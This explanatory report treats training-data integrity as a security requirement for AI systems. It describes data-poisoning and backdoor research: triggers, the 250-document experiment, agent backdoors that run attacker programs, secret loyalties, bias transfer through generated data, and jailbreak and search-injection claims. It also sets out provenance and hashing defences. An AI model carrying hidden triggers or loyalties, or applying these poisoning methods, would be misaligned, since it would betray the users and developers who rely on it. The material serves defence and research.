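# Training-data integrity and algorithmic transparency as security requirements for AI systems

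## What data integrity and algorithmic transparency mean for security

An AI system has data integrity when its training data is what the supplier claims it is, with no unauthorised or hidden changes. Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which outsiders can inspect the system's training method, code, data and the numbers that training produces. Both matter for security because a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions written by a programmer. Anyone who can change the examples can change the system's behaviour without touching the code. For that reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with American, British and New Zealand agencies, treats data as a critical part of the AI supply chain.

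Security specialists use "integrity" in a narrow sense and a broad one. *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier, 2025) explains that in the narrow sense, it means nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit. In the broad sense, it means the data is correct from collection to deletion. A medical record that omits an allergy lacks integrity in the broad sense, whether an attacker deleted the entry or a clerk forgot to make it. A computer can check for tampering on its own by comparing a file with an earlier fingerprint of it, but checking that the data is correct requires comparing it with the facts it should record.

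### How examples become weights

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. A spam filter, for instance, takes in an email and gives out a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the email is spam. The training data consists of pairs: an input x (the email) and a label y (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail). The training algorithm searches for weights w that make the average loss small, the loss ℓ being a measure of how far the model's output f lies from the label:

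L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

In the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Nicolas Papernot outlines stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for finding a model's weights. The algorithm computes the model's error on a batch of examples, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats these steps with the next batch.

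In a very simple filter with one weight per word, the arithmetic is easy to follow. After the filter reads one email, the weight for the word "refinance" changes by

step size × (label − prediction) × (1 if the email contains the word, 0 if it does not)

An email changes a word's weight only if it contains that word. A rare word's weight therefore depends on the few emails that contain it, however large the rest of the dataset is, which is one reason a small number of bad records can matter. The finished file stores only the sum of all the changes to each weight, so a weight of 2.3 looks the same whether honest or hostile emails produced it. In a large neural network, the effects of different examples are mixed together much more, because one example can change many weights and each weight contributes to many outputs.

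A bad line of source code sits in one place, does something a programmer can read, and usually carries the name of whoever added it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a changed line of code, but a poisoned training example is absorbed into the model's learned behaviour. That behaviour is encoded in the model's weights, which number in the hundreds of billions or trillions in the largest models. An auditor can't check for tampering just by repeating the training and comparing the results, because training runs are not normally deterministic and an honest repeat may produce different weights. Specialists can sometimes find hidden behaviour by looking for suspicious patterns in how the weights work together, but this does not reveal the bad example itself.

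### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that it stays authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that it works when its users need it. All three apply to the data, the weights, and the infrastructure (the machines and software that do the training).

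| | Confidentiality fails when | Integrity fails when | Availability fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | a competitor copies private records | an attacker slips poisoned records into a public dataset | a disk failure destroys the only copy |
| Weights | a thief downloads the finished model | an insider swaps the approved weights for a poisoned version | an intruder deletes the approved file |
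| Training infrastructure | a spy reads the rules that filter incoming data | an intruder weakens the filter so that bad records pass | a flood of traffic takes the data centre offline |

Security categories such as integrity and availability describe kinds of harm, and one technique can cause several. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list data poisoning under integrity when it makes a model give the answers an attacker wants, and under availability when it disrupts the service for other users. They also prefer "privacy" to "confidentiality", as most researchers on attacks against machine learning do.

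Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention. Outages cost money at once, so companies already pay for availability, and the think tank RAND has produced a detailed study of how to prevent the theft of model weights, but there is no equivalent for tampering. Banerjee and Aarne are arguing for more work on integrity and have an incentive to make the gap look wide. But Schneier, who approaches the question from general computer security, goes further and calls integrity the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system. He counts altered training data as an integrity violation, along with stickers that make a car misread a road sign and hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

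### Four faults in data

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

Training data can lose integrity through accidents as well as attacks. A worker attaches the wrong label, a script copies the same records twice, or the notes explaining what a column means go missing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists duplicates and missing descriptions among its data security risks because both degrade what the model learns.

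Unrepresentative sampling can make a dataset misleading even when every record is accurate. A mail filter trained only on an English-speaking law firm's mail has little basis for classifying a Portuguese hospital's mail. Random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but a skewed selection biases the result in the same direction each time, so collecting more records from the same source does not help.

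Drift happens after deployment, when real-world data comes to differ from the data a model was trained on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists causes such as a supplier switching a measurement from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware that an antivirus model has never encountered, and a merger that changes which employees open which files. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that slow change points to drift and abrupt change to an attack. The rule is a reasonable starting point for an investigation but isn't conclusive, because a merger can change access patterns overnight and an attacker can make changes slowly.

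People disagree about whether error, skewed sampling and drift count as security problems. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Schneier, by contrast, argues that a system that fails to guarantee accurate data has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody interfered with it, just as a website that exposes personal data has suffered a privacy breach even if nobody looked at the data.

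The way attacks work supports the wider view. A model is dependable only on inputs that resemble its training data. Papernot told the National Academies workshop that training probably leaves a large part of the possible inputs unmodelled, and that some queries there would produce what amounts to random output. Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, attributes the possibility of attacks on machine learning largely to this mismatch between training data and real data. An attacker who finds such a gap doesn't need to alter the dataset. If a spam filter has hardly seen Portuguese, a spammer can write in Portuguese. If a clerk mislabelled a batch of fake invoices as legitimate, the next sender of fake invoices benefits from the mistake. Drift creates another opening, because the remedy is to retrain on fresh data, which gives attackers a new chance to poison it each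 time.

### Three things called transparency

Writers on AI use "transparency" for disclosure, for access and for understanding, and a system can have one without the others.

Disclosure means that the developer publishes how it gathered the data and trained the model, and perhaps the data itself. Access means that an outsider can examine the model, either by sending queries and reading the answers (black-box access) or by studying its weights and internal activity as well (white-box access). A company may publish its weights for anyone to download but keep the training data secret, so that outsiders can study the model without knowing what it was trained on.

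Understanding means being able to say why the model gave a particular output. Disclosure and access don't guarantee it. Someone with every training record, the full code and all the weights would still have to interpret an enormous list of numbers. Phil Venables, who chaired the panel at the National Academies workshop, noted that nobody can fully explain how some AI systems work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to fill this gap by reverse-engineering models' internal workings.

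Openness can also help attackers. Papernot explained that an adversary with a model's weights can adapt the mathematics of training to calculate how the error changes with each part of the input, rather than with each weight, and so find the small alteration most likely to fool the model. Banerjee and Aarne want examiners to have white-box access, since they consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover backdoors. They also want developers to keep their data filters secret, so that attackers cannot design records to slip past them. The two recommendations are compatible because an independent examiner can have access that the public does not.

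### Encryption, hashes, signatures and commitments

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. This keeps the file secret in storage and on the network, but it does not ensure that the contents were true when they were encrypted.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file does, even by one character. A user who downloads a dataset can compute its hash and compare it with the publisher's. The same check works on finished weights, but it is hard to use during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare with.

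A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises dataset owners to sign the original version and advises anyone who later revises it to sign the revision. A signature identifies the key but not the person who used it, so someone who steals the key can also sign files.

A commitment is a value that fixes a model or dataset without revealing it. The owner publishes the value and can later show that it matches the file, but cannot substitute a different file. A plain hash also fixes the file, but anyone who guesses the contents can confirm the guess by hashing it. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random number.

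Cryptographers can prove that cryptographic tools are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and that most defences for them are used because they seem to work. Cryptography can therefore give strong assurance about a training file but very little about what the model learns from it.

### A spam filter with its files in order

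Suppose a company runs an email service with a "spam" and a "not spam" button, and retrains its filter every week on what users report. 150sec, an online outlet, likens this kind of filter to a tally sheet: each word in a spam message earns a mark on the spam side, and each word in a legitimate message a mark on the other. A simple score for a word is then

share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

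Suppose the week's data holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "refinance" occurs in 500 of the spam messages (10%) and 5 of the legitimate ones (0.1%). The word scores 0.99, which is strong evidence of spam. A spammer then opens a few hundred accounts, sends them 500 messages containing the word, and clicks "not spam" on every one. The data now holds 5,500 legitimate messages, and 505 of them (9.2%) contain "refinance". The word's score drops to 0.52, so it barely helps the filter distinguish spam from legitimate mail.

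The company has encrypted every report. The hashes match, so nobody has altered a record since it arrived. Each report carries a valid signature from the account that made it, and a cryptographic commitment to the dataset would confirm that the company trained on exactly these records. All these checks pass, but the filter has learned the wrong rule because the information was already false when the accounts submitted it. Whether the data has integrity depends on what it is claimed to show. It accurately records which buttons the accounts pressed, but it is wrong 500 times about which messages were legitimate.

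In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which groups of spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He does not say how much these attempts changed the filter. He recommends precautions concerning the content of the data and the behaviour of the model, such as limiting how many examples one user can contribute.

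Correctly labelled training data can still damage a system. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker could ruin SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, with spam that the system correctly labelled as spam. They filled the messages with ordinary words, in one version a whole English dictionary of 98,568 entries. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam and began to block legitimate mail. Once attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on. That percentage understates the attack because the messages were so long. At 2% of the messages, the dictionary version contained about seven times as many words and other text fragments as all the original mail together. Checking that each record was authentic, unaltered and correctly labelled would not have stopped any of these messages,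 though a check on size might well have caught them.

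## Who can alter training data, and how much they need to change

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. It determines the level of protection needed, because a measure that stops a stranger on the internet may not stop an employee. For training data, each entry should name an attacker and state where they can insert records, how many records they could change, what they know about the checks, what they want, and how much harm a successful attack would do.

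For the email company's spam filter, one entry could cover the spammer with a few hundred accounts. He can add about 500 false reports, doesn't know the filter's rules, and wants his messages to get through. The harm is more junk mail. Another entry could cover the engineer who maintains the database of reports. She can change any number of records, has read the rules, and could make the filter trust one particular sender, which would let a criminal send convincing fraud to every customer. A cap on reports per account limits the spammer but not the engineer, who can edit the database directly.

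### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker, ranging from slanted answers to backdoors to what they call secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would work for one party's interests in many kinds of situations, without a trigger.

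Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch sabotage with ordinary performance tests, and slanted answers by asking the model repeatedly about political subjects. That is plausible for a broad slant, but a model biased about a single company's products would pass unless a tester happened to ask about them. Backdoors are harder to detect because the tester has to find the trigger. Secret loyalties would be harder still, though Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models cannot scheme for an attacker and doubt that text planted on the web could produce such precise behaviour. Researchers have built backdoors many times, so a threat model can treat them as an existing danger and secret loyalties as a predicted one.

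Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the likeliest attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups, and also include AI systems that have developed their own goals. They leave out criminals who want money, arguing that ransomware and theft pay better. Their ranking covers threats to American national security from attacks on the most advanced general-purpose models. For a spam filter or a bank's fraud detector, however, the likeliest attackers are criminals with a financial motive, such as the spammers who tried to skew Gmail's filter.

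### Six points of entry

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Outsiders can reach the pretraining data fairly easily, but most post-training data is private.

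Anyone who can post on a public web page can try to get text into pretraining, with the aim of slanting answers or planting a backdoor. The attacker can't control which pages a developer collects or keeps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages they replaced real comments with their own text, then ran the copies through the extraction software and filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters let through 5.5% of the pages that carried them. For a crawled page picked at random, the chance that an attempt ends in the dataset is therefore

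0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so the estimate does not account for moderators and anti-bot measures, which would lower it. Another developer's filters would also give a different figure. In the same analysis, they ruled out online adverts as a route because the extraction software never captures advert text. Attackers could also edit Wikipedia or take over a web address listed in a published dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

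Everyone who handled a bought or shared dataset earlier had a chance to alter it, including the seller, the contributors and anyone able to upload a new version. They could pursue any of the aims above, and they often know more about the eventual victim than someone posting web comments does. For example, a set of sample replies for bank customers will probably be used to train a bank's chatbot. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that hospitals, banks and government agencies often train on narrower data with fewer checks.

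Labelling contractors create post-training data by writing example answers or choosing the better of two. A dishonest contractor, or someone who infiltrates the firm, could slant answers on a subject or teach the model to stop refusing requests when a prompt contains a trigger. One person handles only a small part of the data, but that can be enough. Souly and colleagues cite work in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. They also note that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltration much less than that of planting text on the web.

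Anyone with an account can submit user feedback. Banerjee and Aarne describe users who get a chatbot to give biased answers and then rate them highly, which could gradually shift later versions. Some systems also multiply what users submit. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a defence in which a model expands each reported attack into several training samples, so 18 poisoned reports could supply up to about 1% of a 6,000-sample training set.

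Many developers also train on text written by another model. Anyone who controls that model, or has poisoned it earlier, can use it to pass behaviour on to the new one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on backdoors, describes a way to transfer a backdoor from a small "teacher" model to a larger "student". Text that looks harmless can also transfer a bias. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, researchers removed every mention of a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, from a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Models trained on the set still became biased in favour of the subject, even when they came from a different family than the model that wrote the text. Banerjee and Aarne report that an AI judge failed to identify the poisoned samples even when given an exact description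 of how the attack worked.

When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text collected from the web, the rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

Insiders with write access can target anything on the list, and they are the most likely source of a secret loyalty if one ever becomes possible. They can read the filters and write records that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data because the companies expect attacks to come from outside. They are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. An intruder who steals an engineer's password has the same access as the engineer, and so does an AI agent that a company allows to prepare training data.

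### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

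Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of documents matters instead. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving each about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they trained every version three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

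The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, a score for how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250 documents.

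The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the poisoned share of the training data is

420,000 ÷ (20 × number of weights)

which gives 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, and the attack worked about equally well.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. Also, like a rare word in the spam filter, a backdoor's trigger almost never appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to correct what the model has learned about it. This reasoning doesn't extend to sabotage of a model's general quality, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) relates to the share of poisoned text.

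Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. The team took a model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its training, and made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. They then fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result.

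The result for the 72 models is too narrow to show that 250 documents can compromise any AI. The team tested a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because they could measure it without further training. Their largest model is small compared with leading systems. In the language-switching test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't put the 72 models through safety training, so they could not say whether the backdoor would have reached a finished product.

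### Tests of survival in 2026

The TrojAI report summarises an earlier study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Three of the four planted behaviours lasted through post-training: producing useless output, asserting false claims and leaking the model's instructions. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, persisted less strongly.

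Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was a certain kind of file path in the user's request, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figures for the smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in other text, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general benchmarks, so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

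A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, and the agent ran the harmful command on 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise. They used the weaker, rare-string trigger for these runs and didn't test the file-path trigger at low doses. They also didn't vary the amount of clean text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour. It does show that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both this study and the one by Souly and colleagues, so it isn't a fully independent check on that work.

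Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size when they planted an opinion instead of a backdoor. They taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training, the gap fell to 2.6 percentage points. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect after that training, and the two largest kept less than 15%. One possible explanation, which neither team tested, is that instruction data contains many ordinary questions that shift a general opinion back towards normal, but very few examples with a backdoor's trigger.

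These follow-ups used smaller models than the 2025 study, so the count of 250 still hasn't been tested on models with more than 13 billion parameters. However, Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, which is a reason not to rely on size for protection.

A threat model can combine these numbers with the odds of getting text into a dataset. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, placing 250 documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Placing 500,000 would require nearly 400 million. The 190,000 figure understates the difficulty, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Even so, it is safer to plan for an outsider who can place a few hundred documents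 than to rely on the dataset's size for protection.

### Reported cases outside the laboratory

Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a language model from China, by placing text in public code repositories. Their source, the blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), supports a weaker claim. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. With web search off, a prompt that mentioned his name and work led R1 to drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained on the collection.

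They did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and one of the two writers is also the person who claims the success. They report no comparison, such as running the same prompt with an invented name or on a model trained before the collection appeared. The model may have learned Pliny's reputation from news and social media. The prompt also told it to "liberate" itself, which might have worked without his name, since Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes researchers getting past DeepSeek's safeguards with little expertise and no planted data. An effect through training is possible but unproven.

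Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, where the route is clearer. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that the attack used the model's search tool to fetch instructions he had put online months earlier. By that account, the text reached the model through live web search rather than training, so cleaning the training data would not have prevented the attack.

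The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by members of the non-profit American Sunlight Project, calls this "LLM grooming" and attributes to the network a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and said they repeated the claims in a third of their answers, according to The Decoder.

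NewsGuard wrote that the propaganda was "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* restated this as a stronger claim, that the articles enter the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard tested only the chatbots' answers, and a chatbot connected to a search engine can repeat an article that was not in its training data.

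Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a more transparent test. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, most of them from Microsoft's Copilot. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The citations came in response to narrow questions that matched particular Pravda stories, while questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

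Their explanation fits the citations well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot would do best to publish on those neglected subjects, and Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until they filled such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. Their sample was also small, in English, and collected on a single day. Overall, the evidence shows an occasional effect through live web search but doesn't establish one through training. A proper test would compare answers to the same questions, with search switched off, from versions of a model trained with and without the network's articles. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, have already excluded the network's sites from their data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains.

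Some opponents of AI poison data as a protest. TechRadar describes people who want to flood the web with misleading text, and artists who alter their images with a tool called Nightshade so that models learn the wrong thing from them. The protesters hope to make models unreliable enough to discourage companies from collecting creative work. TechRadar reports no measured effect on any commercial model, through training or through search, and notes that companies filter their data first. The movement belongs in a threat model because it adds many people with a motive to poison data, though a few hundred documents are less likely to be enough for degrading a model's general quality than for any other aim.

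### Matching protection to the harm

Nobody yet knows how many documents it takes to plant a harmful backdoor in a large model, so the possible harm is a better guide to spending than the estimated odds. If a failure would only be a nuisance, cheap limits on each point of entry may be enough. If it could injure people or give an attacker control of computers, the operator should assume that some poisoned data will get through and restrict what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents from the rest of the machine and asking a person to confirm risky commands. The measures in the right-hand column are in addition to those in the middle column.

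| Point of entry | If failure is a nuisance | If failure could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Strip out comments; exclude known propaganda sites | Use vetted sources for critical subjects; require human approval for risky actions |
| Bought or shared datasets | Buy from a named supplier; check that the file is the one supplied | Check a sample of records against independent facts |
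| Labelling contractors | Give some records to two workers and compare | Use workers from separate firms; have staff review disagreements |
| User feedback | Cap each account's contribution | Keep feedback out of training until staff have reviewed it |
| Model-generated data | Record which model wrote each item | Use only generating models whose own training the operator can check |
| Insiders with write access | Log every change under a personal account | Require two people to approve changes, with no exception for executives |

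## Recording where data came from and showing it has not changed

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed it and how. A developer with good records can confirm that the file about to enter training is the one its staff approved. If a supplier later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can also find everything that supplier sent and remove it.

### The procedure, step by step

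For the email company that retrains its spam filter every week, the work would go in this order:

1. Register each source before accepting anything from it. The entry gives the source an identifier and records who issued the data, when and how they collected it, where the company stores it and what the licence allows. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* includes all of these in its summary of a provenance standard. User reports and a purchased collection of phishing emails would get separate entries.
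2. Hash every record on arrival, before any script has changed it. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short checklist, also starts tracking at this point. The hash must cover the label as well as the email, or someone could later switch "spam" to "not spam" without changing the hash.
3. Sign each transformation, as official guidance also recommends. One script might remove duplicates and another might strip out attachments. After each script runs, the person responsible for it signs a short file containing the hash of the input, the version of the script and the hash of the output.
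4. Restrict write access. The people who prepare the data should not hold the keys that approve it, so that nobody can both alter a record and sign the result. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models.
5. Log every change in an append-only record, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. An administrator with full control of the company's machines might still replace the whole log, so an outside party should keep a copy of its latest hash.
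6. Check the hashes again when training loads the data, and stop if any of them differ. Weeks may pass between approval and training, and the earlier checks don't cover that time.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, designed a similar procedure for a model that identifies vehicles by sound. In his test attack, he changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car" in a dataset of about 9,600 clips, and the retrained model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars. If the files are unsigned, an attacker could make that change in the label file, the list of extracted features or the file that divides the clips into training and test sets. In Dahme's design, whoever runs a stage signs its output, and the training program stops before loading any data if the hashes don't match.

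Dahme's attack figures need some caution. Trucks made up 2.7% of the clips, so misclassifying nearly all of them should have cut overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but Dahme reports 87.6% both before and after the attack. Perhaps the clean model already missed many trucks, but the label file is a weak point either way.

### Merkle trees

Signing a hash for every record in a billion-record dataset would be impractical. A Merkle tree combines the hashes into a single hash, the root, which the owner can sign.

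With eight records, the owner hashes each record to get h₁ to h₈. The owner then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂. The eight hashes become four, then two (h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈), then the root. Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose an auditor has the signed root and a copy of record 3, and wants to know whether the dataset contains that record. The owner sends three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor then computes

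h₃ = hash(record 3)

h₃₄ = hash(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = hash(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the signed root, record 3 was in the dataset when the owner signed the root, because in practice nobody can find false hashes that lead to the same root. The auditor can check this without seeing the other seven records.

Doubling the dataset adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, the proof for one record in a billion needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes if each hash takes 32 bytes. Each proof covers only one record, so an auditor who checks a thousand records learns nothing about the contents of the others.

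### What checking costs

Hashing a file requires reading every byte of it, and ordinary hash functions do this in sequence, so a chip with many parallel processors does little to speed them up. In a Merkle tree, the hashes on one level don't depend on each other, so a computer can calculate them at the same time. Sentry uses this to hash models and datasets on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training.

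Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with a conventional processor, which took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Sentry was up to 269 times faster for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. The largest gain came with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, which Dahme and several dataset publishers use, Sentry was between 1.1 and 30 times faster on the main test machine, because modern processors have special instructions for that function. Signing the finished hash took about 9 milliseconds.

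Datasets are also difficult to check because training programs shuffle the records and often mix several suppliers' data in one batch. Sentry therefore hashes each record and adds the result to a running total for that supplier, which is calculated so that the order of the records doesn't affect it. After the last batch, the program compares each total with the one the supplier signed. If the model trains while the records are being hashed, it will already have learned from any altered record by the time the totals are compared, and the developer would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model. Dahme's check before loading avoids this, but the computer has to read the data an extra time.

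With batches of 32 records, checking took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images, and 5% for a set of texts. On the conventional processor, it took 41% and 76%. The stored hashes and source labels added 6.5% to the size of the image data and 5% to the text data. These overheads look acceptable, but the tests covered only 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels and about 40,000 short texts. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that suppliers run the signing software securely, so Sentry does not protect against a supplier who signs poisoned data.

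### Swapped images and well-timed edits

Hashes can prevent one kind of attack on large image datasets. Publishers of these datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million.

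To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought expired domains from ten of them and counted the requests, without supplying any images. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

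A publisher can prevent the swap by listing a hash of each image, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. By the paper's 2024 version, six of the ten datasets had added SHA-256 hashes, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The team had also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular downloading program. But MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all released after the paper's first version, had no hashes. Hashes also protect users only if the download software checks them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

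Strict checking also discards harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

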